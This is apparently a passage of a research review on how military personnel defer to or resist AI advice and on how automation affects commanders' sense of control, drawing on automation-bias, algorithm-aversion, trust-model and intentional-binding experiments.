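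As in the aircraft survey, the reversals include corrections of real mistakes. For the students, it is possible to work out roughly how often they followed wrong advice. If their first answers were as accurate as usual in the rounds where the robot disagreed, the figures in the table fit only if they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, yet wrong advice still won more than half the time. (The same sum for the online group gives about 70 per cent for right answers. It also implies that these people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's own analysis, so that figure is less trustworthy.)

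Participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues deferred to the AI much more often than the cadets did, partly because the task was made hard enough to leave them unsure. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. More importantly, they couldn't check anything. A cadet in an easier round could compare the aircraft with a guide, but these participants had to rely on their memory of the symbol on the photograph. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it from the start.

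Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often, particularly as it had introduced itself as fallible. That would have been hard to infer. A student who was right 72 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a perfect robot in about three rounds out of 12, and the random robot disagreed in six. Students who felt unsure could easily have blamed the extra disagreements on their own memory.

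The robot's body made little difference. Students followed a life-sized robot in the room about as often as one on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed their decisions 65 per cent of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdicts in a text box.

People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is mildly reassuring because they may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. But holding fire also carried a risk in the simulation, since participants had been told that enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians. Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. It is better evidence about what people do when they are unsure and can't check than about how often a drone crew would follow wrong advice.

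### Is it the machine or the advice?

Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. People also change their minds when other people disagree with them, so an experiment needs human advisers for comparison.

In the West Point study, cadets were about as likely to switch their answer on the advice of a human analyst as on that of an AI (6.1 and 6.5 per cent), and the difference was similarly small among the matched civilians. The paper does not explain why its summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text. In the full nine-country sample, people switched most often for a human when the adviser was well trained, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

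*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human assistants in a study of 62 U.S. military cadets. Each cadet had worked with one or the other for three months in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. Their options ranged from losing every soldier, with about 6 million deaths in total, to losing every civilian, with about 4 million. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

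After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Few said they were simply following the assistant. They mostly cited saving the most lives or the duty to protect civilians. A commander swayed by an AI may therefore sincerely describe the decision as their own.

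Since the dilemma has no right answer, this result can show that advice influenced the cadets, but not that they relied on it too much. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked twice. Still, together with the aircraft surveys, the result suggests that replacing the AI with a human adviser would not remove most of the effect. In practice, though, one faulty AI, unlike a human adviser, can give the same bad advice to every headquarters that uses it.

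### Missile planning against the clock

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, examined a task closer to command, redirecting the U.S. Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Controllers must quickly decide which missile to send to a new target. Tests of a simple prototype decision aid showed a potential for automation bias, and giving the computer a larger part in the decision did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

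In a later experiment, people planned a strike by matching missiles to missions under various constraints. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, expected planners who were short of time to rely more on the automation. These planners did use it significantly more often, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly.

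This needn't be over-reliance, since a sensible planner would use a helpful tool more often when time is short. But the finding suggests that rates from unhurried experiments may not hold in a crisis. The concern extends to accountability, which Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats as an ethical problem that designers of military decision aids need to consider. A planner who formally chose the missile must still answer for the strike, even without having had time to question the computer's suggestion.

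### From advice to execution

In most of these experiments, the human does the low-level task, such as identifying an aircraft, and the AI advises. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the general public partly on the grounds that fairly junior personnel would do this job. A commander whose software identifies the aircraft and acts on the result has a different job, and over-reliance could be more or less common there.

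There are good reasons to expect more over-reliance when a commander supervises AI that carries out tasks than in the three-step experiment. Participants in the experiment form their own view before they see the AI's, so they have a position to defend. A commander may never form a view about a particular target, and would then have no disagreement with the AI to prompt a second look. Participants must also give a final answer every time, while AI carrying out tasks continues without waiting for one.

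Commanders may also feel less to blame for a bad strike they fail to stop than for one they approve. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are the same. If commanders judge themselves the same way, they may check less carefully when a strike goes ahead unless they object than when it needs their approval. Failing to stop a bad strike would be an error of omission, a kind of error these experiments left out.

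Other features of the experiments could make the problem look worse than it is. Holbrook's robot tried to persuade participants, and in most versions it repeated its objection if they refused to change their minds. Software that flies a drone doesn't normally do this. Holbrook's participants also had to rely on memory, which a commander with a live map doesn't have to do.

The advice in the aircraft surveys and the drone simulation was also no better than chance, and no armed force would knowingly field software that bad. Better software makes fewer mistakes but may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an AI is wrong in half of 1,000 decisions and the human lets 18 per cent of those mistakes through. That gives 90 bad outcomes.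 If a better AI is wrong in 2 per cent of the decisions and the human lets 80 per cent of the mistakes through, there are only 16. The human catches a much smaller share of the mistakes, but there are fewer bad outcomes. Whether 16 is acceptable depends on the consequences of each mistake.

For some tasks, leaving the machine alone is clearly correct. Kahn's essay *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. The Navy's manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Counting how often pilots intervene would therefore show nothing about over-reliance. Researchers would need to look at launches in which the computer failed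 and the pilot had time to respond.

To test the move from advice to execution directly, researchers would present the same wrong target choices as recommendations, as actions that wait for the commander's consent, and as actions that go ahead unless the commander vetoes them. They would count the wrong shots that were fired and the right ones that the commander blocked. They would also need to vary how easy the mistakes were to see.

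## What makes a commander more or less willing to defer?

People tend to hand a task to automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray reported this in 1994, after studying operators of a simulated plant who could choose between automatic and manual control. On this account, a commander who doubts their own judgement may accept mediocre software, and a confident one may refuse software that outperforms them. Either commander may have misjudged the software, themselves, or both.

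Lee and Moray also found that operators' choices depended on which mode they had been using and on their personal leanings. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) builds these findings into a mathematical model in which habit delays switching to or from automation.

### Successes, a failure and a recovery

In the model, an operator holds a belief about how capable the AI is, and trust follows that belief with a lag. After each round, trust moves part of the way towards the belief:

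new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × believed capability

Gao and Lee set s at 0.5, so trust moves halfway each time. Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's belief about their own ability. The choice depends on trust minus self-confidence. An operator using the AI takes over only when this difference falls below −0.27, and an operator working by hand returns to the AI only when it rises above 0.27. The full model also adds random variation.

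Suppose the AI's capability is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, the operator sees every result clearly, and the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6. Trust starts at 0.9, which gives the operator the same initial leaning towards automation that Gao and Lee used. The AI works for two rounds, fails for two and then recovers.

| Round | The AI | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Who does the next round |
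|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.90 | 0.30 | AI |
| 1 | Works | 0.95 | 0.35 | AI |
| 2 | Works | 0.98 | 0.38 | AI |
| 3 | Fails | 0.49 | −0.11 | AI |
| 4 | Still fails | 0.24 | −0.36 | Human |
| 5 | Works again | 0.62 | 0.02 | Human |
| 6 | Works | 0.81 | 0.21 | Human |
| 7 | Works | 0.91 | 0.31 | AI |

After round 3, the operator already trusts the AI less than themselves but leaves it running, and it fails again. After rounds 5 and 6, the operator trusts the AI more than themselves but keeps doing the task by hand. This habit of staying with the current mode causes over-reliance during the failure and under-reliance after it. If the failure had lasted only one round, trust would have recovered to 0.74 and the operator would never have taken over.

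The last three rows assume that an operator who is working by hand can still see how well the AI is doing. This is often true when the AI gives advice. In Gao and Lee's example, an air traffic controller can watch how the radar is working without relying on it. But people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by using it. An AI that carries out tasks is more like the photocopier, because a commander who has switched it off can't see how well it would do them.

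In the model, the operator's belief drifts slowly back to where it began when there is no new information. If it closes one-fiftieth of the gap each round, a rate that Gao and Lee tried, trust falls to 0.07 by round 7 instead of rising to 0.91. Without random variation, the operator would work by hand for about 170 rounds before trying the AI again. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because their data provide little evidence about the rate of drift. But in their simulation, reliance also recovered more slowly when automation carried out actions than when it gathered information. They suggest this may explain why people returned to automation quickly after a failure in some earlier experiments but not in others.

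A commander could shorten the delay by letting the software plan in the background without acting and comparing its plans with what the human did.

The evidence for the model comes from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurising plant while faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in how much they used the automation. Gao and Lee had tuned it to the same data, so this shows that the model can describe such behaviour but doesn't test whether it can predict it. The threshold seems to be needed, because operators usually spent a whole four-minute trial in one mode, and the model accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation when the threshold was set to zero.

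### A long run of success

In the model, trust moves halfway to the latest belief each round, so everything before the last five rounds accounts for only about 3 per cent of current trust. An AI that has worked a thousand times would therefore lose the commander's trust after a failure almost as fast as one that has worked ten times.

Yet the review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate, probably because operators pay less attention to it. The model's operator sees the failure in round 3, but an operator who has watched the software succeed for weeks may no longer be looking, and so may miss a failure that would otherwise reduce their trust.

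### After people see the AI make a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies, with about 2,400 people in total, on how people respond when they notice an algorithm's errors. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, while a statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results. Others saw how their own predictions had turned out, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

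In studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human predictions. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation, because in one study the alternative to the algorithm was another participant's predictions.

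This fits poorly with the idea that people simply compare trust with self-confidence. Gao and Lee's equation gives good and bad results equal weight, so an operator who sees enough results ends up with an accurate view. But Dietvorst's participants could recognise that the model was better on average and still refuse to use it. One old suggestion is that people are sure a machine will make mistakes but believe a human might get everything right.

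Participants in these studies chose once, for all ten students, whether to use the model, and could not overrule it in a particular case. That is closer to switching on an AI that carries out tasks than to accepting a piece of advice. A commander who lets software pick targets for a whole mission makes a similar choice. But forecasts of students' success are nearly always a little wrong, while a targeting system may be right for weeks and then hit a bus. The studies also don't show whether early errors reduce willingness to defer more than late ones, since everyone who saw the model's errors saw them before the paid forecasts began.

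### Time pressure and stakes

The evidence is mixed on whether pressure makes people defer more to automation. The missile planners in the experiment by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues used automation more when time was short, but the operators in Bainbridge's 1972 example overrode their computer more when they were busy.

The theory that Gao and Lee extended could explain both results. In this theory, the threshold for switching shrinks when time is short, so a hurried operator should switch on weaker evidence, whether towards the machine or away from it. Gao and Lee did not test this prediction, and it needs testing because the theory fits opposite findings so easily.

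The threshold grows when a decision is important or risky, because people deliberate longer. Unlike an AI adviser, an AI that carries out tasks keeps acting while the commander deliberates, so high stakes could prolong reliance on it even if they make the commander more suspicious. None of the military experiments varied the real stakes. The nearest behavioural evidence comes from Holbrook's simulated drone missions, where participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

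### Expertise

Experts generally defer less. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. In the aircraft-recognition surveys, people who had done well in practice also changed their answers less often, but this was sensible because the AI was right only half the time.

Both results fit Lee and Moray's account, in which skill makes people more confident in themselves. That confidence helps only when the expert is better than the AI. An officer with 20 years' experience may be more likely than others to catch a poor system's mistakes, but also harder to persuade that a good system is better than they are.

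Professionals turn down useful help from algorithms outside the laboratory too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites two surveys. In one, only 31 per cent of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions. In the other, many of the 240 firms surveyed made forecasts without algorithms. The firms that used them made fewer errors, although this may be because better-run firms were more likely to adopt them.

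### Cadets who ignored the labels

Soldiers can also ignore an AI almost completely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon, and watched 12 short films in which a stranger appeared, sometimes carrying a gun, a camera or a phone. Some films had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The cadets could click the mouse to shoot, but only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

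The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they saw for themselves, partly because the instructions had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

This is reassuring when the labels are wrong, but it may have led to worse decisions when they were right. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper films of one set, the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when he had a camera. In the other 71 per cent they shot someone who posed no threat, so correct labels could have prevented many mistakes.

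The labels may still have had a moderate effect, since the margins of error are too wide to rule one out. The experiment also didn't compare cadets who had received the warning with cadets who hadn't, so the role of the warning is a guess. Another difference from Holbrook's experiment seems just as important. Holbrook's participants had to answer again after the robot gave its opinion, whereas the cadets didn't have to respond to the labels on the screen. Software that marks objects on a commander's map could easily have as little effect.

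### What officers say they would trust

Most of these experiments recorded what people did, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges what they would trust. In October 2023, each officer rated nine imaginary cases in which the Army uses a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko varied nine features of the cases at random to estimate how much each feature mattered on average, a method called a conjoint experiment.

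The officers answered on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
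| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |

Officers trusted AI under shared control more than either fully autonomous AI or AI that a human operated manually. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the AI worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had adopted it.

The largest effect is hard to apply to reliance because the officers knew how many civilians had died, which a commander can't know when deciding whether to use a system. The officers may have given low ratings partly because they disapproved of the result. The cases described technology that forces use for jobs such as strikes and gathering intelligence, so they are better evidence about fielded systems, including executing AI, than about software that advises on whether to go to war. Lushenko nevertheless presents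 the study as evidence about strategic decision-making, and argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level.

More importantly, the ratings measure attitudes. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the survey recorded no such decisions. He says the findings contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. A survey can't settle that, because an officer who sincerely insists on human oversight may still approve a machine's recommendations without questioning them.

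Conversely, Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they don't trust. They might do so because they are ordered to, or because they expect the enemy to use something similar. So raising officers' trust scores might do little to change how they use AI, and low scores don't guarantee that anyone will check its work.

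### Does a small adjustment give control?

People who reject an imperfect algorithm often accept it if they can change its output. In the first of the three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had done on a mathematics test. They knew that a statistical model's predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all. Another could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20. (A fourth group saw the model's predictions and could use them however they liked.)

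People were considerably more willing to use the forecasting model when they could modify it, even slightly, and they made better predictions as a result. In the second study, the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more control.

The adjustment gives people control in the sense that it changes the final number, but the limit on its size matters most when the model is badly wrong. If the model puts a student at the 40th percentile and the student is really at the 75th, the largest permitted correction still leaves an error of 25 percentile points. Likewise, a commander who can shift a drone's search area by a kilometre has some influence over the search but can't send the drone to a different valley.

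The improvement also seems to have come mainly from people using the model more, not from their corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made forecasts worse. The naval game suggests one way this could happen in command. After a loss, its players often changed the timing of their attack, although their defence mattered more.

A nearly useless adjustment may be harmless at a forecasting firm, where everyone gains if it persuades people to adopt a better method. It is a serious concern in a weapon system, because it might persuade the commander to accept responsibility for decisions that the software has mostly made. In the third study, people who could adjust the model also came to believe more strongly that it was better than they were, and were more likely to choose an algorithm again. The model really was better in these studies. With a bad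 system, the same ability to make adjustments would presumably produce over-reliance and leave the commander more satisfied with the process.

So a commander's satisfaction with an interface is poor evidence of how much control it provides. A better test is whether the adjustments a commander is allowed to make could correct the system's most serious plausible mistakes.

### The price of making people resist

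Most proposed remedies for over-reliance make people more inclined to resist the AI. Whether this improves decisions depends on how good the AI is and on whether people resist it in the right cases.

Suppose a commander faces 100 decisions with two possible answers each. Alone, the commander would get 70 right and the AI would get 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34 decisions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. A commander who always follows the AI gets 90 right. Now suppose a remedy for over-reliance makes the commander keep their own answer in half of the disagreements, without helping them tell when the AI is wrong. On average, the commander avoids 3.5 of the AI's mistakes but rejects 13.5 of its correct answers, so the number of correct decisions falls to 80.

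With an AI that gets only 60 right, the same remedy raises the total to 65. A remedy can therefore appear to work well in an experiment with deliberately bad advice, yet do harm when used with a good system.

**Committing to a judgement first.** A commander who writes down a decision before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Participants in the three-step experiments all did this, so the experiments can't show how much it helps. It isn't enough to prevent deference, since Holbrook's students deferred to the robot in most cases where its answer differed from theirs. The method also takes time and may make people defend a wrong first answer. A commander can hardly use it for each of the hundreds of small choices an executing AI makes, but could write down in advance what the AI should do in a few critical situations.

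**Training with deliberate failures.** Letting trainees see the AI fail should make them watch it more closely. But Dietvorst's participants saw an algorithm fail during practice, and many of them abandoned it although it was better than they were. If half of the exercises contain a planted failure, trainees may learn that the AI fails half the time. Training would probably do less damage if it showed when the software fails, for example when vehicles are under trees, and kept the overall failure rate realistic. It should also let trainees see the software recover because, if the model is right, people who have switched it off will be slow to notice that it has recovered. None of the military experiments tested such a programme. In the AI wingman game, practice without planted failures made people use the automatic mode more.

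**Explanations.** The written description of the AI wingman changed how much players delegated without clearly improving their scores. Transparency didn't bring Skraaning and Jamieson's power-plant operators the same benefit when automation ran whole procedures. General reassurance seems to do little once people see a mistake. In the 2015 admissions study, Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, but those who saw it err were still less willing to use it.

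**Showing uncertainty.** A display that shows when the AI is likely to be wrong could help people decide when not to defer to it, unlike the general warning the Australian cadets received. The confidence score in the naval game did not show this, though a commander could easily mistake it for the chance of success.

The pasteurising plant study is more encouraging. Some operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. Operators who heard the informative sound matched their trust more closely to the automation's performance, and adjusted it faster when the automation developed a fault. The sound did not give a probability, but it let operators notice trouble as it developed. The study had only 24 participants, and the result may not carry over to a battlefield, which is noisier than a juice factory.

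Even an accurate display is of limited use if the commander can't do better than the AI in the doubtful cases. In the example above, suppose the display flags 20 of the 100 decisions, including 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes. The commander follows the AI in the other 80, of which 78 are right, and decides the flagged ones alone. If the commander gets 70 per cent of those right, the total is 92, two more than by always following the AI. If the flagged cases are harder for humans too and the commander gets only 60 per cent right, the total is 90, the same as always following the AI but with more work. The display helps most when the commander knows something the AI doesn't, as the players of the inventory game did when they could see that a delivery had never arrived.

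## Do commanders still feel in control of what AI carries out?

People usually feel less in control as a machine takes over more of a task. Experiments on giving orders suggest that commanders may have no stronger sense of causing the result than people who only watch, though they may still accept responsibility for it. But none of these experiments used an AI that chose its own detailed actions, and researchers disagree about what the experiments' main measure captures.

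### How to measure a feeling

The simplest way to measure whether people feel in control is to ask them. After a task, participants rate how much they caused the result or how responsible they felt for it. These explicit ratings are easy to interpret, but people may give the answer they think they should give.

Many researchers therefore prefer an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people's key press causes a tone, they tend to perceive the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each happens alone, so the interval between them seems shorter. Researchers treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, or feeling of control.

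Some experiments simply ask people to estimate the interval. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, did this with a simple aircraft simulator. One trial went like this:

1. The participant watches an aircraft follow its planned route. Another aircraft appears in the way, marked by a red circle.
2. The participant chooses a new heading, sets it with a scroll wheel and presses a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirm the press.
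3. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message appears to show whether the manoeuvre has resolved the conflict.
4. The participant estimates the time between the press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

Suppose the real delay is 1,500 milliseconds, and a participant estimates 1,300 after choosing the heading but 1,700 after the computer chooses it. Researchers would take the longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. Because people are bad at judging short intervals, researchers compare average estimates over many trials.

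### Handing over one manoeuvre, step by step

Berberian and colleagues tested four arrangements, and the computer detected the conflict in all of them. In the first, the participant did everything else. In the second, the computer also chose the heading. In the third, the computer also set it, so the participant only had to press the button. In the fourth, the participant just watched. The 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in flying. They completed nine trials under each arrangement, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

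Participants estimated longer intervals and gave lower ratings with each step that the computer took over. The third arrangement is the most relevant to command. Participants pressed the same button as in the first, and nothing happened until they pressed it, yet they seem to have had a weaker sense of causing the result. A commander who approves a plan that software has prepared is in much the same position. The commander still has the authority to refuse the plan, but may not feel that they made the decision when they approve it.

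The arrangements made no significant difference to the estimates when the delay was 750 milliseconds. The comparison with the fourth arrangement is also less direct, because participants had no button to press and timed the interval from the green light instead.

Berberian and colleagues also report that the two measures were closely related, with an average within-participant correlation of −0.84. But each correlation used only four points, one for each arrangement, and any two measures that changed steadily from the first arrangement to the fourth, as these did, would correlate strongly. The correlations also don't show that people who feel more in control than others perceive shorter intervals.

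The simulator also had only one level of decision, a single change of heading. A commander who sends out aircraft might still decide how many to send while the software makes hundreds of smaller decisions. Making the larger decision might preserve most of the commander's feeling of control, but the experiment couldn't test this.

### Giving the order

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied people who decided what to do but left the action to someone else. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, subordinate and "victim". The subordinate had two keys, only one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock. Pressing either key produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and any shock came with the tone.

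In one condition, the subordinate chose freely and earned €0.05 for each shock, while the commander only watched. In the other, the commander told the subordinate which key to press, and both earned the money. After every trial, both estimated the time between the subordinate's key press and the tone. The actual interval averaged 500 milliseconds.

| Role | Average estimate | Stated responsibility |
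|---|---|---|
| Subordinate, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Subordinate, following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, only watching | 475 ms | – |

By this measure, commanders felt no more agency when they decided on every shock than when they decided nothing. Subordinates also seemed to feel less agency under orders than when they chose for themselves, so the feeling they lost did not pass to the commander. Caspar and colleagues call this result "socially pessimistic" because nobody in the chain seems to feel that the act is fully theirs.

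In the same experiment, the women estimated 477 milliseconds when they ordered someone else to press a key of their choosing, and 437 when they chose and pressed it themselves. The difference was statistically significant. However, the commanders only spoke, and signals from one's own movements contribute to the sense of agency, so the difference could be due to not pressing the key rather than to the role of commander.

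In a second experiment, with 33 women, the commander also pressed a key, which displayed an order on the subordinate's screen. The commander then estimated the time from her own key press to the tone. In the first condition, the subordinate had to carry out the order. In the second, the computer randomly replaced some orders with their opposite, so the commander could not predict the result. In the third, the subordinate could disobey.

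After a correction for the real delays, the commanders' estimates did not differ significantly between these conditions. The responsibility they reported did, averaging 90 per cent when the subordinate had to obey, 64 per cent when the computer scrambled the orders, and 42 per cent when the subordinate could disobey.

Caspar and colleagues conclude that the commander's role matters, rather than whether she speaks or presses a key. The design doesn't fully support this. A commander's interval now included the time the subordinate took to respond, so the researchers could not compare it with the interval of someone who acted directly. The evidence that people feel less in control when they give an order than when they act therefore still comes from the first experiment, where only one of the two people pressed a key.

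The second experiment may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. Commanders gave similar interval estimates whether the subordinate carried out their orders or the computer scrambled them. Perhaps they felt equally little agency in both cases, but long, variable intervals are also harder to estimate.

In the first experiment, commanders, who had someone else carry out their orders, were slightly harsher than free subordinates. They ordered an average of 31.6 shocks in 60 trials, while free subordinates gave 29.2. In the second experiment, free subordinates were harsher, giving 36.3 shocks while commanders ordered 31.3. Caspar and colleagues had not predicted this reversal. They suggest that subordinates took advantage of the victim no longer being able to tell who had made the decision. This is a reason to think that people's behavior depends on whether a decision can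 be traced to them, as well as on their distance from the act.

### Why feeling and stated responsibility diverge

A commander in the first experiment could rate her responsibility at over 80 per cent and show no sign of feeling that she had caused the shock. Caspar and colleagues attribute this mainly to social pressure, arguing that commanders report feeling responsible because they know they should. Participants would find it harder to adjust an estimate in milliseconds in this way, because few would know which answer looks good.

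The commanders may have given these ratings honestly, though. They did decide who received a shock, so a high rating was accurate, and they could reach it by reasoning without consulting their feelings. In the second experiment, their ratings fell when the computer or the subordinate could thwart their choice, as one would expect if they understood how much control they had. They also gave these ratings once, after the session, but estimated the intervals after every trial.

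An officer who says after a strike that they were responsible may be sincere and correct, even if the strike didn't feel like their own act when it happened. The missing feeling is harmless if only the acceptance of responsibility matters, but not if the feeling is part of what holds people back. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants watched someone else give the punishment rather than giving it themselves, and obedience rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent. That distance from the act may have made it easier to go along with. But Milgram didn't measure participants' sense of agency, so his result can't show that a loss of it caused the increase.

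### When a machine presses the button

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) replaced the human subordinate with a robot in one of three conditions. In each trial, participants pressed a key to order a shock or no shock. They either made the decision and a human carried it out, made the decision and a robot carried it out, or passed on the experimenter's order to a human. A live video showed them the victim's hand, which twitched when a shock arrived.

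The estimated intervals did not differ between the three arrangements, and a statistical test that can support the absence of an effect favoured no difference. But stated responsibility and one of the brain responses did differ.

| Arrangement | Stated responsibility | Extra brain response to a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a robot | 86.2% | 8.5 µV |
| Ordering a human | 75.6% | 5.1 µV |
| Passing on an order to a human | 55.8% | 5.4 µV |

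The brain response in the table is the P3, an electrical signal that peaked about 340 to 440 milliseconds after the tone. It was larger when participants saw a shock than when they saw none, and the difference was greater when a robot had carried out the order than when a human had. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly to a victim's pain when no other human shares the responsibility.

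Participants felt more responsible when commanding a robot than when commanding a human, which seems to ease the worry that commanders will use machines to avoid responsibility. But two later brain responses showed no clear difference between the two. Participants also ordered about 22.5 shocks in 60 trials whether they commanded a robot or a human, so feeling more responsible didn't make them gentler.

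More importantly, the robot had no discretion and only pressed the button the participant ordered. If an AI chooses the target or route, the commander could blame it and truthfully say that they didn't make that choice. The high ratings for the robot may therefore not carry over to the systems that worry people most, and could even reverse. A study of this question would need a robot that sometimes chose whom to shock or how hard.

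Participants also never gave a shock directly, so this study can't show whether all three arrangements weakened the sense of agency or none did. The analysis of intervals covered only 28 of the 48 participants. Some of those left out gave estimates that hardly followed the real delays. Others ordered shocks almost always or almost never, so the analysis omitted the people whose choices were most consistent.

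### Cadets, officers and privates

Military life might change how people experience their own decisions. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues gave Belgian soldiers and civilian students a version of the shock task in which participants pressed the keys themselves, either by choice or on an experimenter's orders.

Civilians gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders. First-year officer cadets did not. In a second study, new cadets and privates also showed no difference, but senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant, showed the same pattern as civilians. Caspar and colleagues think these results suggest that following orders weakens the sense of agency even in free choices, and that training officers to be accountable restores it.

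This is possible, but the studies compared different people rather than following the same people through training. The first-year cadets had only just started their programme, so military life had had little time to change them. Senior cadets also had university degrees, unlike most privates. When they chose freely, senior cadets differed significantly from the privates but not from the new cadets.

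The scoring is another source of uncertainty because it measures each estimate relative to the participant's own average. This works well for finding a difference between free and ordered actions, but poorly for finding a generally weak sense of agency. A cadet who felt fully in control in both conditions could get much the same scores as one who felt little control in either.

Officers may have a stronger sense of agency when they press a key themselves, but nobody in these studies commanded anyone. The studies therefore don't show that officers feel agency over what their subordinates do, let alone what their software does.

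### What strengthens or weakens the feeling

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) found that users felt less in control with a better system. Participants saw a moving cloud of dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. Sometimes they chose the direction, and sometimes a computer chose and they had to press the corresponding key. In half of the trials the computer also showed how confident it was. The analysis covered 34 people.

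Participants underestimated the interval between the press and a sound by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 127 with the most reliable one, so binding was strongest with the worst system. This difference appeared only when the computer showed its confidence. Yet participants preferred the reliable system and rated its usefulness at 67 on average, against 45 for the unreliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more mental effort into a task when they can see that the system is poor, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency.

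A commander might therefore feel most in control of the software that needs the most watching. That feeling would be useful if it came with closer attention, but choosing software because it produces the feeling would be a mistake.

Another of their results conflicts with the aircraft experiment, where leaving the choice to the computer weakened binding. When the computer showed no confidence score, binding was stronger if the computer imposed the choice (156 milliseconds) than if participants made it themselves (121 milliseconds). The tasks differed in many ways, but together the results make it hard to argue that automation always reduces the feeling of control.

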